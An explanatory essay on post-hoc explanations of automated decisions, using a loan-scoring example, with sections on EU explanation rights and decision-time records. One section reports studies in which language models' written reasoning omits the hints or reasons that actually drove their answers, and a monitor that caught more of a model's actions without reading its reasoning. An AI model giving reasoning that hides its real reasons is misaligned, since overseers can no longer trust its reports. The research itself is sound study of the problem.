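A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision given after it was made. The most common software methods are local, meaning they explain one output at a time. Some, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed. Others give a counterfactual, a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) uses a refused loan as an example. An explanation of the first type is that Mr. Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal, and one of the second type is that he would have received the loan with €10,000 more income. These methods work, at least in principle, with any model, and the owner does not have to disclose how the model works.

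SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the "players" are the inputs. Let v(J) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set J have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants generally. With two inputs, a and b, the credit for a is

Φ_a = ½[v(a) − v(none)] + ½[v(a, b) − v(b)]

This is the average of what a adds when it comes first and what it adds when b is already there.

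Suppose a lender calculates a score f = 2a + b, where a is years in the current job and b is savings in months of income. It lends to anyone who scores at least 7. The average applicant has a = 1 and b = 1, and one applicant has a = 3 and b = 2.

| Inputs set to this applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3 |
| Years in job only | 7 |
| Savings only | 4 |
| Both | 8 |

She is 5 points above the average. Her years in the job add 4 points and her savings add 1, whichever is counted first, so SHAP attributes 4 of the 5 points to her years in the job and 1 to her savings.

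Now suppose that long-established factories start to close, and the people with the longest service become the most likely to lose their jobs and default. If reliability of repayment was once measured by 2a + b and is now measured by −2a + b, this applicant has gone from well above average (8 against 3) to below average (−4 against −1). The lender's software still gives her 8 points and a loan, and SHAP still attributes 4 points to a and 1 to b. This explanation is correct because the model has not changed, but SHAP's formula uses only the model and its inputs, so it cannot show that the link between a and repayment has reversed.

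Counterfactuals have the same limitation. Someone with one year in her job and two months' savings scores 4, and the lender could tell her that she would have got the loan with two and a half years in the job. This was reasonable advice before the closures, but following it afterwards would get her the loan just as she became a worse risk.

SHAP values can reflect a change in the inputs. If applicants' average time in a job rose to three years, and the lender updated the average, the first applicant would get no credit for a, although her score would still be 8. An analyst who tracked these credits over several months might notice that the applicants had changed. To find out whether the score still predicted repayment, the analyst would have to compare past scores with what borrowers later repaid.

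### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues object to using these methods when the giver and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan has no such incentive, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. The bank usually chooses the method and its settings, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision.

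In the example, the refused applicant's single year in her job contributed nothing to her score when compared with all applicants, because one year is the average. Compared with successful applicants, whose average might be (3, 2), it lowered her score by 4 points. A lender worried about complaints from young people, who have rarely been in a job for long, could choose the first comparison. Both calculations are correct, so she could not accuse the lender of lying.

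An outside examiner may not be able to help her much. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that in more typical cases testing the decisions directly would be better. Where society is unwilling to leave the owner any discretion, they would forbid opaque models.

### When an explanation narrows things down

Even an honest explanation may reveal little about a complicated model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a person already knows about the kind of model in use. The prediction then rules out every model of that kind that would have given a different result in this case. The explanation is informative if it further narrows down how the model might treat other cases.

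In the loan example, suppose the first applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum and knows the average applicant's values. She has two more years in her job than the average, and SHAP attributes 4 points to them, so each year adds 2 points. The same calculation gives 1 point for each month of savings. From these weights and her score of 8, she can work out the whole formula. But if the model might be a decision tree of any depth, she could not infer anything certain from the same explanation about how it scores anyone else.

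Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods, on data in tables.

| Method | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of small depth |
| Anchors (simple rules that nearly always give the same result) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of small depth |
| Gradients (how fast the output changes with each input) | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
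| Counterfactuals | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose output can change only at a limited rate |

Collecting more explanations does not solve the problem, since the negative results also hold for any finite number of them. The proofs concern what somebody can conclude with certainty, so an uninformative explanation may still be a useful hint to an engineer looking for a bug. They also suggest a remedy, publishing a guarantee about the model's simplicity or stability along with the explanation. The guarantee would help applicants understand the model, but it would not show whether the model is out of date. Even the applicant who worked out the whole formula could not tell from it that long service had become a bad sign.

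### Explanations that move the blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can also make it harder to hold the right people responsible. People blame one another partly for the reasons they act on. A system that seems to give reasons may therefore seem capable of deserving blame, and draw attention away from its developers.

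An explanation may also make the people affected by a decision seem to have had more control than they did. If an applicant is told that she needed two and a half years in her job, she and others may conclude that the refusal was her own doing. Lima and colleagues warn that developers could exploit both effects to make a scapegoat of the system or the applicant. Scapegoating the applicant is like Elish's moral crumple zone, except that there the blame falls on the operator.

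Lima and colleagues argue this point but do not test it in an experiment. They cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm. In bail decisions, for example, people blamed AI systems about as much as human judges. But those studies do not establish that adding an explanation increases the blame. The point about applicants is more convincing for software that stays in use after conditions change, because a counterfactual explanation treats the model as fixed and mentions only what the applicant could have changed.

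### A defence from medicine

Critics of post-hoc explanations in medical AI say that these explanations only approximate what a model does. One critic called them "fool's gold", and one study found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Doctors' explanations of their own judgements often do not match the mental process behind those judgements either, but colleagues rely on the explanations.

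Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence is a 2024 study in which radiologists used AI to help find lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the software also highlighted the areas that had influenced its output. The highlighting made them more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge less favourable results. Some teams did worse with explanations than without them, for example, and some users trusted a system about as much when the explanation was empty as when it was real.

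Much of this defence survives the criticisms, partly because the two sides are discussing different situations. Bordt and colleagues exempt cooperative settings, and count medical diagnosis as one "to a degree". A radiologist and a software supplier both want the right diagnosis, and the radiologist can check a highlighted area against the scan. The setting stops being cooperative if the patient is harmed and sues the hospital.

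The defence is less useful for deciding whether to keep using a system. Software that recognised a patchy pattern as bacterial pneumonia might highlight the same patch before and after COVID-19 arrived. This explanation could help a doctor reconsider the diagnosis, but only if the doctor already knew about the new disease. Hatherley and colleagues also support adding "institutional explanations", which cover who designed a system, why they made their choices, and how they worked with its users. These are more relevant to whether a system should stay in use because they are about people's decisions. An institutional explanation could include the date of the last review and the name of whoever decided to continue using the system.

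### Whether written reasoning reflects the real reasons

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may still be a later account of the decision rather than a record of it. One way researchers have tested this is to add something that influences the answer and see whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

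The other way is to remove the reason a model gives and see whether its answer changes. Researchers at Stanford and three other institutions did this in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026). They asked language models whether patients qualified for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, they edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and asked again. For example, if a model had said a patient's cancer was not advanced enough, the new record would describe a more advanced cancer.

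GPT-4.1 reasoning step by step did best, changing its decision in 65% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 59.5%, and the worst of the six set-ups in 26.6%. Explicitly asking a model to list what would have to change raised the rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

A clinician checked a sample of the edits and found about 80% valid. Even if every faulty edit had caused an unchanged decision, the best rate would rise only to about 81%. A model might also have given a true reason but left out a second one, making its explanation incomplete rather than false. Either way, fixing the stated problem would not get the patient into the trial.

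These two experiments measure different things, so the higher percentages in 2026 do not show that models have improved. The newer experiment also used models from 2025. Together, the experiments suggest that written reasoning is useful evidence but not a reliable record of why a model made a decision. Anthropic's replays of its security tests also suggest this, since a monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning.

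### Records made when the decision is taken

A decision-time record is evidence saved when a decision is made, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. A full record would include the inputs, the software version, the assumptions behind the decision, the conditions that would reverse it, and the name of the person in charge.

VERDICT, the Stanford researchers' system, produces much of this automatically. Suppose a trial accepts only patients who have stage IV cancer, have a kidney function of at least 60, and are not pregnant. A patient's notes list stage III cancer and a kidney function of 75 but do not mention pregnancy.

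1. A language model turns the trial's criteria into separate conditions.
2. It looks for each condition in the notes and marks it as observed, filled in by a stated rule, or unknown. Here the hospital's rule might be to treat silence about pregnancy as "not pregnant".
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient qualifies.
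4. A second calculation finds the fewest changes that would reverse the decision.
5. A language model puts the result into words for the doctor.

The doctor would learn that the patient does not qualify because of her cancer's stage, that she would qualify if it reached stage IV, and that "not pregnant" came from a rule, not from her notes. The language model handles the text but does not make the decision, so in the formal version of the case, the stated reasons always determine the result, and making the listed changes always reverses it.

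This did not make VERDICT less accurate. On 363 pairs of patients and trials from an established benchmark, it made the right decision 84% of the time with GPT-5-mini, and it beat the other systems with all three language models tested. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing which system wrote them preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 cases and the alternative in three, with five ties. The purely language-based systems applied the rules for missing information inconsistently. Even when the researchers applied the rules to each condition for them, these systems made the decision the rules required only 71% to 81% of the time.

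*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* acknowledges that the language model can misread a patient's notes, and the solver will then draw valid conclusions from a wrong fact. Of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the benchmark in the GPT-5-mini test, 31 came from how it filled in missing information and 10 from misinterpreting text. The patient records were synthetic, and were shorter and tidier than a real hospital's.

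### What a record would need to say about the process

VERDICT's record concerns one decision under fixed rules. If the organisers changed the trial's kidney limit and nobody updated the formal version, the system would consistently apply the old limit and give a verified derivation each time. The researchers treat accountability as a property of a decision and its derivation, not of the model's track record. That is reasonable for a patient challenging a single decision, but somebody deciding whether to halt the system mainly needs its track record.

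A lender could keep a second record for the process as a whole. The table continues the loan example.

| Part of the record | For one loan | For the process |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Three years in the job, two months' savings, score of 8 | Software version, and the borrowers whose data shaped the formula |
| Assumptions | The savings she declared are correct | People with longer service repay more reliably |
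| What would reverse it | Less than two and a half years in the job | Long-serving borrowers default more often than others for three months |
| Person in charge | An officer who can reconsider the loan | A manager who can halt lending |

The right-hand column gives somebody a specific fact to check and a reason to stop. If the Australian department had kept such a record, it would have listed the assumption that the law required a penalty whenever an officer rejected an excuse. Staff changing "must" to "may" in that provision could then have searched for every process that relied on it.

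*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes an arrangement that would cover both columns. Experts would first build a network of probabilities that sets out the factors in a decision and how each affects the others. A language model would read the documents, but the network would do the reasoning. An institution would authorise the network and decide in advance when somebody may revise it. It would also review the accumulated logs for inconsistencies, which could show that the network's assumptions no longer suited the conditions. Leonelli illustrates the idea with decisions on benefits but has not tested it, and describes translating ordinary language into the network's categories as an unsolved problem.

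### What records still miss

People can only write down the assumptions they are aware of making. If the Australian department's policy staff and lawyers misunderstood each other, as the department says, neither group would have listed its own mistake. A record can still help if someone from the other group reads it.

Logs of a machine's actions also leave out what people knew, which is why investigators could reconstruct the Cruise car's movements but not what its remote agents had seen. To be able to show who knew what, an organisation needs to record warnings, who received them and what the recipients decided, including decisions to carry on. Staff who expect a lawsuit may write less, or write only what will look good later, so the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe can affect records as well as explanations.

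A record cannot prevent harm if it does not reach the people who need it, as happened with Knight's emails and the analyst's note about the building in Minab. Such records help investigators afterwards, and people who know they exist may be more careful. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum with power over the people responsible. Cruise had a video of the dragging when it gave regulators incomplete written reports, and the Pentagon had not published its findings on Minab by late November.

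Finally, an explanation cannot supply reasons that nobody had. The Australian reviewers' estimate of what an officer would have decided may be a fair basis for compensation, but it does not explain the original decision.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found she could not afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

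The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. If the score described to the woman differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain the difference. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

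The words "actually applied" are useful because they rule out a plausible explanation of a different calculation. But the court also said that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Günther and colleagues found such counterfactuals uninformative for complicated models unless the recipient also knows something about the model's stability. A counterfactual may still help a person correct an error in her data.

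The lender in the example could comply fully with this ruling while using a formula that no longer predicts repayment. Its customers could learn how it had used their data, but the explanation would not have to include other borrowers' repayment records. An expert in the Austrian case thought the woman should also receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The list could show her that the rule was inconsistent, but not whether it still predicted repayment.

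The right can also be slow to enforce. An Austrian court had issued a final ruling in the woman's favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it declined to do so. The EU ruling came more than five years later and sent the case back to Vienna.

### Explanations and logs under the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human makes the final decision. The deployer must explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in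 it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending regulation did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that define the listed high-risk systems. The exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly also appears to apply to this right, because its wording covers the whole Act. If so, people assessed by those systems could rely only on the GDPR.

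The Act's logging duty is more relevant to why a system was still running. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify situations where a system may present a risk, and must support monitoring after sale. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, the logging duty starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The duty does not give the people affected a right to see the logs, so an applicant may get an explanation of her own case while the evidence of a wider problem stays with the company and its regulators.

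Companies may also delete the logs before anyone discovers the problem. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Australian cancellations had been unlawful for 17 months when a lawyer raised the problem. If the agencies had kept logs for only six months, those from the first 11 months would have been gone by then. For a process that may run for years, a suitable period should be much longer than the minimum, though data protection law may limit how long a company can keep personal data.

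The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office stronger powers to obtain explanations than an individual has. The office can order a company to explain its AI systems, give access to them, and keep any documents needed for an investigation. It can fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers apply to companies that the office supervises directly, such as those that build both a general-purpose AI model and the system based on it.
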